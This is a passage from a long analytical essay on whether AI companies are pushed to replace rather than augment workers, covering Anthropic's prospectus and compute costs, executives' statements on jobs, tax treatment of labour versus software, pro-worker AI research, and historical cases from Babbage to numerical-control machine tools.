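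The whole $895.4 billion equals about 2.2 per cent of $40 trillion, but it covers almost two decades of spending, while the $40 trillion covers one year of work. Annual amounts are therefore more useful. The nearly $450 billion due by the end of 2030 comes to about $106 billion a year.

Anthropic's rivals have to pay for computing too. According to Fortune (2026), the consulting firm Bain & Company has estimated that the AI industry will need $2 trillion in annual revenue by 2030 to justify its spending on computing, and expects it to fall $800 billion short.

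| | Amount per year | Share of $40 trillion in knowledge work | Share of $1.2 trillion in software spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitments, next 12 months | $70 billion | 0.18% | 6% |
| Anthropic's commitments, average to end of 2030 | $106 billion | 0.27% | 9% |
| Revenue the AI industry needs by 2030 (Bain) | $2 trillion | 5% | 167% |

Anthropic could cover its commitments without taking a large share of anybody's wages. Its revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 comes to $68 billion over a year, almost as much as its computing bill for the next twelve months, though it also has staff and other costs to pay. But if Bain is right, the industry as a whole needs more money than the world spent on software in 2025, so AI companies have to find customers who will pay from budgets other than software.

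They could do that with tools. If AI made knowledge workers 1 per cent more productive, the extra output would be worth about $400 billion a year. Anthropic could collect its $106 billion by charging customers about a quarter of that gain, and nobody would have to lose a job. For the whole industry to earn $2 trillion on the same terms, AI would have to raise knowledge workers' output by 20 per cent.

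The customer results in Anthropic's prospectus suggest that gains of this size are possible in some jobs but still rare in others. According to Cabot Wealth, an investment newsletter, the software company Salesforce reported that each developer's effective output had risen by 151 per cent in a year. Law firms in one study recovered 4.3 hours per lawyer each week, about a tenth of a forty-hour week, while staff at the International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, saved about an hour and a half and PayPal's sales employees saved 45 minutes, less than 2 per cent of their time. Anthropic presumably chose satisfied customers, and people do not always use the time they save to do more work.

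Cabot Wealth concludes that Claude is impressive in a few specialised uses but offers little to most knowledge workers. The customer examples measure time saved or output per employee rather than the number of employees no longer needed, which fits Anthropic's stated aim of making workers more productive. But a company whose developers produce two and a half times as much may decide to employ fewer of them.

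A seller can usually charge more for a substitute than for a tool. Suppose a claims clerk costs an insurer $60,000 a year. A tool that makes the clerk 10 per cent more productive is worth up to $6,000 a year to the insurer, while a machine that does the whole job as well as the clerk is worth up to $60,000. Actual prices can be far lower. Cabot Wealth reports that the consulting firm Accenture capped its own spending on Claude at $29 per employee per month, or $348 a year, though staff can exceed the cap if they charge the cost to a particular budget.

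Those sums are the most a buyer would pay, and competition can push the price of either product well below them. Fortune reports estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are reducing the price of using AI by 30 to 50 per cent a year. If several companies sold equally good machine clerks, the insurer might pay little more than the cost of running one, and the insurer or its customers would keep most of the saving. The seller's motive therefore depends partly on whether it can stay ahead of its rivals.

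Fixed costs make the larger market more tempting. Tully (2026) added up seven computing contracts in Anthropic's original filing, worth $630 billion in total, and found that the company could not cancel 70 per cent of them by value (*Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*). Anthropic has to pay for that capacity even if customers do not want it. If sales of tools fell short, managers would have a strong reason to start selling products that replace workers, even if they had never set out to do so.

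An addressable market is therefore weak evidence that a company intends to replace people. It shows that the company wants investors to compare its revenue with the value of human work. Either a large productivity gain or large job losses could produce the same revenue, and Anthropic's prospectus mentions only the productivity gain as the company's near-term opportunity.

### What company heads say about jobs

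Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given the public stark warnings about unemployment, while the company's prospectus describes more productive workers. One would naturally expect nearly the opposite, with executives reassuring the public about jobs and promising investors lower payrolls.

In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within five years (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI’s economic impact*). That June, Anthropic started a programme to fund economic research with grants of up to $50,000. Amodei repeated the warning in an essay in January 2026.

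In the prospectus that October, Anthropic told investors that AI "may come with economic disruption", similar to the effects of earlier technologies "but greater in magnitude". It also committed $200 million to study the effects with governments, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Amodei named economic disruption again, alongside misuse and loss of control, in a message when the shares began trading in November. The passages quoted in news reports gave investors no estimate as blunt as half of entry-level jobs.

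On a cynical reading, the warnings are advertising. ION Analytics' *Anthropic’s white-collar doomsaying perfect pre-IPO theatre* calls Amodei's essay "a terrific sales pitch" for a company about to sell shares. Someone who hears that a product may soon disrupt half of all entry-level office jobs will probably conclude that it is powerful and that many employers will want it. In the weeks around the essay, investors were already worried that Anthropic's products could replace many white-collar workers, and ION describes market turmoil as the fear spread from software companies to professional services. Amodei could therefore impress investors with a public warning while his lawyers kept the prospectus cautious.

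Amodei gave a more charitable explanation in Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). He said he expected AI to improve very fast and, as powerful systems came closer, had wanted to say so "more forcefully, more publicly". Albergotti reports that the prediction about jobs upset the Trump administration, which is awkward for a company subject to American regulation. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct affects, according to the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

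These readings are compatible. If Amodei believes that AI will soon do much of the work of junior office staff, he has good reason both to warn the public and to tell investors that the market is huge. His statements are reasonable evidence of what he expects Claude to be able to do, but much weaker evidence that he wants it to take people's jobs.

He could also be sincere and wrong. An economist interviewed by Platformer suspects that some people who sell AI are "a little high on" their own supply, and objects that they treat the loss of office jobs as worse than the loss of other jobs. Sellers who overrate their product would exaggerate both the threat to workers and the opportunity for investors without meaning to deceive anyone.

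A company's silence about workers in its prospectus is weak evidence that it is indifferent to them. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic wrote so much about the risks to shareholders and so little about the risks to everyone else. But a prospectus is written for people who may buy the shares. The law requires a company to describe what could damage their investment, and the loss of a clerk's job at an insurer usually does not damage it.

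Musk's public statements are closer to his company's pitch. In November 2025 he told an investment forum in Washington that work would become optional within ten to twenty years, like growing vegetables as a hobby. Six months later, SpaceX told investors that AI products for businesses were by far its largest market. Musk makes little effort to describe AI as an assistant, though he presents the end of necessary work as good news.

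Sam Altman of OpenAI has changed his tone the most. In 2014 he warned about an idle class, and in 2026 he gave assurances that the company does not want to automate everything. He may have been responding to politics, since voters and politicians had grown more hostile to AI and talk of replacing workers had become damaging. He may equally have learned from the evidence, since OpenAI's chief economist says that people who use ChatGPT for work mostly use it to complement that work. OpenAI has raised most of its money privately, so outsiders cannot easily check whether investors heard the same message.

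## The argument that incentives are skewed towards replacement

When a company replaces a worker with a machine, it saves the worker's wages, but society may gain much less. The worker may spend months looking for another job, and the government loses the tax on the wages. Some economists think that gaps like this between private gain and social value lead developers to build too many substitutes for workers. They do not object to automation as such, but they argue that companies would automate less and buy more tools for their workers if taxes and other incentives did not favor replacement.

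### The Turing trap

Brynjolfsson made the best-known version of the argument. He claims that augmentation creates more value than automation, and that too much automation could leave workers unable to reverse it.

He supports the first claim with a thought experiment about Daedalus, the inventor of Greek legend. Suppose Daedalus had built machines 3,500 years ago to do every job in Greece, such as herding sheep, making pots, repairing carts and bleeding the sick. The Greeks would have had endless leisure, but only the goods and services of their time. Most of the value that economies have created since then has come from new goods and services rather than cheaper versions of old ones. The new goods also created new work, and about 60 per cent of people now have occupations that did not exist in 1940.

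The thought experiment shows that new goods are worth more than cheap copies of old ones, but not that people have to invent or make the new goods. If Daedalus had also built machines that could do research, the Greeks might have got modern medicine without doing any work themselves. Brynjolfsson's better evidence is that median wages have grown more than tenfold since 1820, which would be hard to explain if machines had mostly made workers less valuable.

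He thinks three groups lean towards automation anyway. Professors need student projects that are new, useful and achievable, and replicating a human ability is an easy choice because people have already proved that it is possible. Managers can swap a machine into one task without reorganising the business, then measure whether it performs better. Cutting labour costs is also often easier than finding new customers, and many investors like businesses that can grow without hiring.

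Policymakers tax wages more heavily than machines, and they do too little to encourage training. Brynjolfsson cites an estimate that companies may need to spend nine dollars on workers' skills and other human capital for every dollar they spend on machine learning. But workers, unlike machines, can quit and take their skills to a competitor, so each company has a reason to spend less on training than would be good for the economy.

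His second claim is that putting workers' knowledge into software weakens their bargaining power. A claims clerk who knows which garages inflate their bills has something the insurer needs and cannot take away, so the clerk can ask for more money or argue against a bad rule. Once that knowledge is in software, the insurer owns it and can copy it, and the clerk has much less to bargain with.

If this happened to most workers, economic power would move to whoever controlled the machines, and Brynjolfsson expects political power to follow. Governments could still share out the proceeds, but recipients could do little if the owners later changed the terms. He calls this the Turing trap, an equilibrium in which people without power have no way to improve their position.

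He compares it to free trade. Economists proposed that the winners from trade should compensate the losers, but the winners gained power and went back on the bargain. The comparison makes the trap plausible but doesn't show that it is inevitable. Pensioners, for example, do little paid work, but they vote, so governments are usually afraid to cut their pensions. But pensioners live partly on taxes from workers, and a fully automated economy would have no workers.

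### Which inventions make workers more valuable

Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, wrote *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence* (2026) with David Autor. They call a technology "pro-worker" if it makes human skills and expertise more valuable by expanding what workers can do.

Expertise earns a high wage only if employers need it and few people have it. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year, while school crossing guards earn around $40,000, although both jobs involve preventing collisions. Almost any able-bodied adult can learn to be a crossing guard within three days, but a controller needs years of classes and then thousands of hours of apprenticeship.

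Acemoglu and colleagues sort technologies into five kinds:

| Kind of technology | What it does | Example | Effect on the value of expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour-augmenting | Makes workers better at tasks they already do | An electric cable stripper that replaces a hand tool | Up or down |
| Capital-augmenting | Makes existing machines better or cheaper | A lighter, faster cable stripper | Up or down |
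| Automating | Takes over a task from workers | A robot that installs cable | Down |
| Expertise-levelling | Lets less expert workers do an expert's task | A pulse oximeter, which lets a medical technician measure blood oxygen without a laboratory test | Up for the newcomers, often down for the experts |
| New-task-creating | Creates work that needs new expertise | Ethernet and fibre-optic networks | Up |

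A better cable stripper could hurt electricians, even though the tool itself replaces nobody, because it lowers the price of their work. Suppose ten electricians each become twice as productive, and competition halves the price of installing cable. If customers wanted no more cable than before, five electricians could do all the work.

Customers usually buy more when a price falls, and the price elasticity of demand measures how much more. If the elasticity is a constant *e*, halving the price multiplies the quantity customers want by 2<sup>*e*</sup>. Each electrician now does twice as much, so the number needed is 10 × 2<sup>*e*</sup> ÷ 2.

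| Elasticity of demand | Work demanded, compared with before | Electricians needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times | about 7 |
| 1 | 2 times | 10 |
| 1.5 | 2.83 times | about 14 |

The same tool could therefore remove three in ten jobs or add four for every ten, depending on how much more customers buy when the price falls. Claims clerks are probably near the top of the table or above it, because people don't have more car accidents when claims become cheaper to process. In this example, each worker does twice as much at half the price, so each brings in as much money as before. If the price fell by more than half, each would bring in less, and wages could fall too.

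Automation is worse for the people who do the task, because a robot would do the extra work however much demand grew. New tasks have the opposite effect. Office networks needed a lot of complicated cabling that almost nobody knew how to install, so electricians who learned had a scarce skill without taking work from anyone. Acemoglu and his co-authors therefore call technology that creates new tasks the only unambiguously pro-worker kind.

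New jobs do not always bring new expertise. Brynjolfsson praises Amazon for reinventing the bookshop instead of just installing robot cashiers. But of the at least 1.5 million jobs Amazon created between 2000 and 2024, most were in warehouses and delivery. Newcomers could learn the work quickly, so the pay was low, and automation now threatens many of those jobs.

History partly supports the emphasis on new tasks. Labour's share of American income rose during the first eight decades of the twentieth century, despite extensive automation. Acemoglu and colleagues credit this mainly to new kinds of expert work. Labour's share of the value produced in manufacturing then fell from 74 per cent in 1981 to 46 per cent in 2016. New work kept appearing after 1980, but much of it was professional, technical or managerial and required far more education than the factory and clerical jobs that machines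 had taken over.

So new tasks can be good for workers as a whole and do nothing for a particular machinist who has lost his job. The word "unambiguously" is also justified only if we count an invention's harms separately. Cars created work for mechanics but destroyed the trades that depended on horses. The three economists acknowledge that most real technologies combine several of their categories, and a combination can easily have an ambiguous effect on workers even if one of its parts does not.

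### Why companies may choose the wrong kind

Employers should want tools that make workers more productive, so the economists have to explain why the market would supply too few of them. Part of their explanation is that some workers are paid more than they could earn elsewhere, perhaps because a profitable product depends on what they know. Economists call the extra pay a rent.

Suppose an insurer pays a clerk $60,000 a year, but the clerk's best alternative job pays $45,000. If a machine can do the same work for $55,000 a year, the insurer saves $5,000 by buying it. But the economy has spent $55,000 to free up a worker whose labor is worth only $45,000 elsewhere, so it is $10,000 worse off. The clerk loses $15,000. Acemoglu and colleagues cite research by Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo suggesting that companies direct automation at tasks with high rents, where workers earn well above what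 they could get elsewhere. Managers in a dispute with a union may also want machines that make them less dependent on its members.

Developers also have reasons to favor replacement. If customers mainly want to cut costs, developers will sell them automation. The leading AI companies have built the skills and sales teams for this, which makes another automation product cheaper to develop than a new kind of tool to help electricians. Start-ups often build on the large companies' systems or hope to sell to them, so they tend to build automation too. Economists call this path dependence, meaning that earlier choices make some later ones cheaper than others.

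A good tool for electricians would also need records of unusual faults and how experienced people fixed them, which a general-purpose model may lack. Schneider Electric, an electrical equipment company, has one such tool, an assistant that reportedly halved the average time its engineers took to write maintenance reports. At a panel described in MIT Sloan's *Pro-worker AI doesn’t just happen. Companies need to act*, Acemoglu said that technology companies' business models "are not really aligned" with helping workers in this way.

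The last cause is ideology. Acemoglu and colleagues argue that AI researchers treat AGI as the highest goal of their field, and that this affects what they fund and build. At the panel, Acemoglu called this ambition "the enemy of pro-worker AI".

Rents are a stronger explanation than ideology because they create a clear gap between what a company gains and what the economy gains. If ideology led companies to neglect more profitable tools for workers, a company with no interest in AGI could make money by selling them. The three economists themselves expect the market to correct some of these mistakes in time.

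Acemoglu and colleagues also have little direct evidence that the mistakes are common. They write that no authoritative estimates exist, and that anecdotes suggest much of the current effort goes into automation and AGI. In the abstract of the Brookings version, they write that the market failures "lead to systematic underinvestment" in pro-worker AI, but in the National Bureau of Economic Research version they write more cautiously that the failures "may lead to underinvestment".

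They consider two other explanations: that tools for workers are less profitable, and that companies expect AGI to make those tools obsolete. They reject the second as a bad bet because they believe AGI is distant. But a company that believes AGI is close has a self-interested reason not to spend years on a tool for electricians.

### How taxes favour machines

The most measurable part of the argument concerns tax. Brynjolfsson imagines two businesses that each make a billion dollars in profit, one with a thousand workers and the other with none. The first brings in much more tax, because its workers pay tax on their wages. This gives a government good reason to worry about the second business, but it does not explain why an owner would prefer it, since the profit is the same. Explaining the owner's preference requires comparing a worker and a machine in the same job.

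In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020) estimated that tax takes 25.5 per cent of what an American employer spends on a worker. This is mostly payroll tax, at 15.3 per cent of salary, and income tax, at about 10 per cent. They put the effective tax rate on equipment and software at about 20 per cent in 2000, 10 per cent in the 2010s and 5 per cent after the 2017 tax reform.

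About half of the fall between 2000 and the 2010s came from depreciation allowances. A company can deduct the cost of a machine from its taxable profits, traditionally over several years as the machine wears out. Congress let companies deduct more of the cost at the start, and in 2017 let them deduct all of it in the first year. The total deduction is the same, but the tax savings are worth more because they come sooner.

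The 2017 rule was temporary, and by 2025 companies could deduct only 40 per cent of the cost immediately. Congress then restored the full deduction permanently. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025), this cut the effective tax rate on a corporation's new equipment from 10.8 to 3.3 per cent. The rate on software fell to 1.8 per cent, from 13.3 per cent for custom programs and 20.2 per cent for ready-made ones. The service used a different model from the 2020 study and gave no rate for labour, so the two sets of figures are only roughly comparable. The payroll tax rate has not changed.

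These rates can make a machine cheaper than a worker even when it uses more of society's resources. Suppose a clerk will do a job for $48,000 a year in take-home pay. A software system that can do the same job costs $200,000, loses a fifth of that value in a year, and has to earn its investors 5 per cent after tax. The tax on the software applies only to the return left after depreciation.

| Cost to the insurer in the first year | Without tax | With tax |
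|---|---|---|
| Clerk | $48,000 | $64,430 |
| Software: loss of value | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Software: investors' return | $10,000 | $10,183 |
| Software: total | $50,000 | $50,183 |

After a 25.5 per cent tax, the insurer must spend about $64,400 for the clerk to take home $48,000 ($48,000 divided by 0.745). After a 1.8 per cent tax, it must spend about $10,200 for the investors to receive their $10,000 return ($10,000 divided by 0.982). The clerk is $2,000 cheaper than the software before taxes, but the software is about $14,200 cheaper once taxes are included. The clerk could compete only by accepting take-home pay of less than about $37,400. Some workers would accept lower pay and so bear part of the tax themselves, which would give the insurer less reason to replace them.

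Most of the difference in this example comes from the tax on labour. If the investors' return were also taxed at 25.5 per cent, the software would cost about $53,400, still well below the cost of the clerk. The actual tax cuts had a similarly small effect on prices. The Congressional Research Service estimates that the 2025 law reduced a corporation's total cost of using equipment by 2.5 per cent and software by 1.7 per cent. It also estimates that a corporation's spending on training is taxed at 1.8 per cent, the same rate as software, so the tax system penalises an insurer for paying its clerks but not for training them.

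In their tax study, Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18 per cent on labour and 27 per cent on capital. Replacing the rates of the 2010s with these would reduce the range of automated tasks by 4.1 per cent and raise employment by 4 per cent. The welfare gain would be equivalent to only a 0.38 per cent increase in consumption. These numbers depend on uncertain estimates of how strongly workers and savers respond to taxes.

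The study's central idea is that automation does harm with little benefit when a machine is barely more profitable than a person. A company that is nearly indifferent between the two saves almost nothing by choosing the machine. If taxes have already pushed employment too low, the harm from losing another job far outweighs that saving.

Two American think tanks dispute this argument. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2020) disputed a related MIT report's comparison of the taxes on labour and machinery, warned that taxing machinery more would hurt wages, and called the report part of a panic about automation. Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that the 2020 study ignores the productive work that self-checkout machines free supermarket cashiers to do.

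The second objection is only partly fair. In the study's model, workers can move from automated tasks to the remaining ones. Employment still falls, because automation lowers wages and some people decide not to work. But the model has only one kind of worker, so it cannot show whether a particular cashier would find a better job.

### What workers want automated

Another way to look for a skew is to compare what developers build with what workers say they want. Yijia Shao and colleagues at Stanford University, including Brynjolfsson, did this in *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025). They surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations on 844 tasks from their jobs. Workers first considered whether they enjoyed a task and whether they feared losing their job, then rated on a five-point scale how much they would like AI to do the task for them completely. The researchers also asked 52 AI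 experts which tasks AI agents could already handle.

Workers favoured automating 46 per cent of the tasks. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. When asked how involved people should be, workers in 45 per cent of occupations most often chose an equal partnership with AI.

The researchers then matched start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator to the tasks their products could do. Of these matches, 41 per cent were with tasks that workers had little wish to automate. AI could already do some of these tasks, but not others.

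The mismatch is real, but it is weak evidence of a bias towards unwanted automation. Workers did not favour automating about 54 per cent of the tasks, so start-ups that picked tasks at random would have chosen unwanted ones more often than the actual start-ups did. The comparison is rough, because a match does not show how well a product sells or whether it leaves a person in charge.

Workers' wishes are also an imperfect guide to their interests. A clerk at an insurer may gladly hand over the dull half of the job, then find that the insurer needs only half as many clerks. Customers have interests too, and some would like claims settled in seconds even if clerks preferred to settle the claims themselves.

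### Can anyone tell in advance which technology is pro-worker?

Joshua Gans, an economist who co-wrote *The Turing Transformation*, responded to the 2026 paper by saying that he did not know what pro-worker AI was and doubted that anyone else did. He shares the paper's goal of using technology to spread income more equally, but objects that nobody can tell whether a technology is pro-worker by looking at it.

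He sees a paradox in defining pro-worker technology as technology that expands people's abilities and makes their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so if a tool gives more people an ability, each person who already had it may earn less.

Gans's best example is education, which is also expertise-levelling. When few people could read and write, those who could did very well. Schools then taught everyone else, and literate people no longer earned much of a premium. Gans does not remember anyone objecting that universal education was bad for workers. He also doubts that economists can predict what a new tool will do. For example, the 2026 paper says that an AI aid that suggests lesson plans for groups of pupils might lead schools to hire more teachers. Gans likes the idea, but points out that the aid might also let less skilled people teach, which would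 make it expertise-levelling.

The 2026 paper by Acemoglu and colleagues contains more evidence for his point. They compare an app that guides cleaners with disabilities through their work with the app Amazon uses to manage delivery drivers. They guess that the two apps use much the same technology, and say that the intention behind it makes the difference. They call the first app potentially pro-worker but withhold that label from the second. If an employer can turn one into the other, a developer cannot determine when writing the software whether it will be pro-worker.

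The argument about literacy is less damaging than it looks. Acemoglu and his co-authors never said that expertise-levelling technology was bad, only that some workers lose from it. The same is true of literacy, which presumably hurt professional scribes by exposing them to more competition. Gans has shown that "pro-worker" is a poor name for everything that benefits society, but those who coined the term had already conceded this.

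He would instead start by asking what the market fails to price. Fossil fuels were a clear case, because the people burning them did not pay for the pollution. He accepts that the 2026 paper briefly addresses this question, but finds it hard to connect its answers to the policies it recommends.

*The Turing Transformation* argues more positively that automating one task can raise the value of many workers' skills. Many jobs combine a task that requires a rare skill with others that many people can do. If a machine takes over that task, people without the rare skill can enter the job. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb conclude that the effect on inequality depends more on whose tasks a machine takes over than on whether it automates or augments. A tool that doubled what surgeons could do, for example, might widen the gap between surgeons and everyone else without automating anything.

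Taxi driving is a good test of the argument. Ride-hailing apps gave directions to people who did not know the streets, and let them work without the expensive licences that many cities required. Acemoglu and colleagues say the number of American taxi drivers and chauffeurs rose by about 60 per cent between 2000 and 2018, although the counts in their notes, about 289,000 and 780,000, imply a rise of 170 per cent. Drivers' average earnings fell from 67 to 55 per cent of the national average.

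On either count, drivers' combined earnings rose relative to the average wage. Existing drivers faced many more competitors, while newcomers got work they evidently preferred to their alternatives. The two sides agree on almost all of this. Acemoglu and his co-authors decline to call ride-hailing pro-worker because of its effect on existing drivers, whereas Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would give more weight to the newcomers.

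The newcomers gain only as long as machines do not take over the rest of the job. Driverless taxis, which already operate in several American cities, may end this. British weavers lost a similar advantage. Spinning machines made yarn cheap, which increased the demand for weavers, but factories then mechanised weaving too, and weavers' earnings fell by two-thirds in the early decades of the nineteenth century.

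The critics are therefore most convincing about AI that takes over part of a job. Its effect depends on how much more customers buy and which tasks remain, and neither the developer nor an economist can know this for certain beforehand. The critics' arguments are much weaker against a system that can do every task in the job. Brynjolfsson's warning about bargaining power is strongest in that case, and it does not depend on predicting the effect of any single product.

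Rents, taxes on wages and the risk of losing trained workers to competitors all meet Gans's demand for something the market prices wrongly. They give American companies a reason to automate jobs in which a machine is only slightly better than a person, or even slightly worse. They explain much less about jobs in which a machine is far cheaper, because companies would automate those under any tax system. A developer that expects AGI to do most work at a small fraction of the cost of a person would want to build it even if the government taxed clerks and software the same way.

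## The argument that employers want control over work

Critics of capitalism have long argued that employers automate partly to gain control over how people work, and that this control can matter to them as much as the wages they save. An employer may want a machine even if it costs as much as the worker it replaces, because workers ask for raises, join unions, go on strike, make mistakes and leave for other jobs.

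Employers' desire for control is hard to separate from their desire to cut costs, because strikes and resignations cost money too. The best test would be a case in which employers had to choose between a machine that left workers in charge of the work and one that did not. The American historian David Noble thought he had found such a case in the machine shops of the 1940s and 1950s, though the argument that employers want control is much older than his work.

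### Babbage and the division of mental labour

Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed a programmable computer, argued in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures* (1832) that an employer who divides a job into parts can buy exactly the skill each part needs. Suppose a clerk spends two hours a day on decisions that require someone paid $50 an hour, and six hours on routine work that someone paid $20 an hour could do. One clerk doing everything earns the higher rate for all eight hours, which costs $400 a day, but dividing the work between two people costs $220. The person doing the routine work is also easier to replace, and so has less bargaining power.

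Babbage thought employers could divide mental work in the same way. His model was Gaspard de Prony, an engineer who had to produce enormous mathematical tables for the French government after the Revolution. Whittaker's *Origin Stories* describes how a few mathematicians wrote instructions for a middle group and for sixty to eighty clerks at the bottom. Many of the clerks were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers.

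The clerks could do the work because the method of differences turns a hard calculation into additions. The squares 1, 4, 9 and 16 differ by 3, 5 and 7, and each difference is 2 more than the last. To find the next square, a clerk adds 2 to 7, then adds the result to 16, and gets 25 without multiplying. Babbage designed his Difference Engine, which he never finished, to do the clerks' work. The Italian scientist Luigi Menabrea suggested that Babbage's later Analytical Engine, also never finished, could replace the middle group as well.

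Whittaker, who helped lead a walkout at Google in 2018, argues that both of Babbage's engines were tools for controlling labour. Her best evidence is what Babbage wrote about machinery in general. He praised it as a check "against the inattention, the idleness, or the dishonesty of human agents", and he warned that strikes encourage employers to look for machines to replace the strikers. In one of his examples, manufacturers neglected a method of rolling gun barrels while welding them by hand was cheap, then turned to it when the welders went on strike. The strike gave the manufacturers a reason to want more control, but it also changed their costs.

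Whittaker is less convincing when she interprets the engines' printing mechanism as a way to watch the operator. Babbage had a simpler reason to want it, since errors in navigational tables caused shipwrecks and a machine that printed its own results would spare people from copying them.

She also traces Babbage's ideas to slave plantations in the West Indies, where overseers divided the work, set its pace and recorded what each person produced. British industrialists read plantation management guides, and Babbage recommended that factory owners collect similar records. Whittaker shows that the methods were alike and that Babbage followed the debate over slavery, but she does not show that he took the design of his engines from a plantation. He borrowed more directly from de Prony's tables and the punched cards of the Jacquard loom.

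### Braverman and the separation of planning from work

Harry Braverman, an American writer who had worked as a coppersmith, turned these ideas into a general theory of modern work. In *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974), he argued that employers keep breaking up skilled jobs because workers who understand a whole process can decide how to do it and how fast. Much of his evidence came from Frederick Taylor, the American engineer who founded scientific management.

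According to Pasquinelli's *Vectors for Workers* (2025), Braverman found three steps in Taylor's system. Managers first collect what workers know and turn it into rules. They then move the planning into an office, because Taylor wanted "all possible brain work" removed from the shop. Finally, they use what they have learned to give each worker detailed written instructions.

An insurer could follow the same steps by asking experienced clerks how they spot an inflated repair bill, writing the answers into a manual and making every clerk follow it. New clerks would need less training, and a programmer could turn the manual into software. Companies that buy step-by-step records of people's work to train AI also collect what workers know, but they no longer have to turn it into rules first.

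Noble agreed with Braverman about what managers wanted. But he thought Braverman tended to assume, when writing about automatic machine tools, that managers had got what they wanted.

### Two ways to automate a machine tool

A machine tool, such as a lathe, cuts metal into parts. In the 1940s, skilled machinists controlled these tools with cranks and levers, so they also controlled the pace of the work. They often held back output to avoid a cut in piece rates or to make the work last. Taylor had tried to stop this and largely failed.

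After the Second World War, engineers developed two ways to make these machines automatic. In record-playback, which General Electric (GE) demonstrated in 1947, a machinist made the first part by hand while a magnetic tape recorded the machine's movements. Playing back the tape made copies of the part. In numerical control, a programmer in an office worked from the engineering drawing, calculated the cutting tool's path and broke it into hundreds or thousands of coded instructions. *Social Choice in Machine Design* (Noble, 1979) describes record-playback as a way to multiply the machinist's skill and numerical control as a way to bypass it.

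John Parsons, who made helicopter rotor blades in Michigan, came up with numerical control. He persuaded the US Air Force to pay for its development in 1949, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) did most of the research. Until 1953 only one machine-tool builder had invested its own money in the technology. In 1955 the Air Force agreed to buy, install and maintain more than 100 of the machines in its contractors' factories, when the only complete one was in the MIT laboratory. It also paid the contractors to learn how to use them. By 1959 the military had spent at least $62 million on numerical control.

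GE developed record-playback during a bitter conflict with its workers. In January 1946, 15,000 union members at its plant in Schenectady, New York, joined a national strike, which won them a raise of 18.5 cents an hour about two months later. That November, *Fortune* magazine published "Machines Without Men", which promised machines that never got tired or demanded higher wages. The article inspired Lowell Holmes, the engineer who led GE's record-playback project. He later recalled that his team had not told the union about the project.

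Yet Holmes's team built the machine that depended on machinists. They also expected it to save labour, since one expert could record a tape and lower-paid operators could run copies of it. Anger about the strike may explain why GE wanted automation, but not why customers preferred numerical control.

Noble's interviews suggest that control over work was one reason managers preferred numerical control to record-playback. Someone who saw a demonstration of record-playback asked instead for a machine "that will do what we say, not what we do". A GE engineer who had worked on both systems told Noble that record-playback left speeds and output to the machinist, while numerical control meant these decisions were "placed firmly in the hands of management—and why shouldn't we have it?" The interviews took place decades after the choice, so some of these people may have been explaining it with hindsight.

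### What happened on the shop floor

Managers hoped that numerical control would let them hire less skilled operators, use the length of the tape to set the pace of work, and stop machinists from deliberately working slowly. It mostly disappointed them. Cutting tools wore down, castings varied and programs contained mistakes, so someone had to watch the machine and correct it. Many companies first gave the job to unskilled people, then found that they needed experienced ones. Workers also went on strike over pay for the new jobs, and one strike closed GE's plant in Lynn, Massachusetts, for a month in the winter of 1965.

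Operators could still slow the machines with a dial, and in some shops Noble found every dial set to 70 or 80 per cent of the programmed speed. Some managers responded by programming the machines to run at 130 per cent, so that a dial set to 70 per cent would still give 91 per cent of the intended speed. Others locked the dials, but then operators could not make the adjustments needed to produce good parts.

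One company tried giving the operators more control. They worked without foremen or a punch clock, scheduled their own parts and learned some programming. Morale improved, and absences and scrapped parts fell. When the union asked to extend the experiment, the company ended it. Managers said the bonuses would cost too much, but a union official who had taken part said the managers were afraid of losing control.

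A state-owned weapons factory in Kongsberg, Norway, had much the same computer-controlled machines as GE's plant in Lynn and made similar products. GE did not let operators at Lynn edit the programs, but operators at Kongsberg did so routinely, and the factory kept the corrected tape once a programmer had approved the changes. A programmer there told Noble that "the operator knows best". Noble acknowledged that Kongsberg, where a powerful union had a say in new technology, was unusual even in Norway. But the factory shows that managers could use numerical control without keeping programming away from machinists.

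### Control or complicated shapes

The main rival explanation is that numerical control could make parts that record-playback could not. Record-playback can only repeat a cut that someone has already made, by hand or by tracing a pattern. The Air Force wanted aircraft parts whose curved surfaces required a machine to move along four or five axes at once, often in hard metals. Noble admits that record-playback could not meet these requirements.

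It had other faults. *Forces of Production* (Noble, 2011), first published in 1984, reports that customers complained about its 200 or so electronic tubes and about errors it copied from patterns. Small inaccuracies in the recording added to those in the playback. GE's engineers thought they could fix many of these problems, but ran out of money.

Noble replies that skilled machinists could make more than 90 per cent of metal parts, so record-playback could have served most of the industry. Record-playback was accurate to a thousandth of an inch and did not need a computer or a mathematician. The consultant John Diebold thought it suited small workshops, but these workshops never heard of it because GE offered it only to companies that built machine tools.

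Only numerical control could make the parts the Air Force wanted, so its choice doesn't need to be explained by a desire to control workers. Air Force money also explains much of what other companies did, because it guaranteed builders customers for numerical control but not for record-playback. Even a manufacturer that trusted its machinists therefore had little reason to finish developing record-playback.

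The desire for control explains more about how managers used the machines. GE didn't have to stop operators at Lynn from correcting simple programs in order to make complicated shapes. Noble asked two managers at a Connecticut plant why operators didn't write programs themselves. They first said the work was too difficult, but after he answered their objections, they admitted that management didn't want operators to do it.

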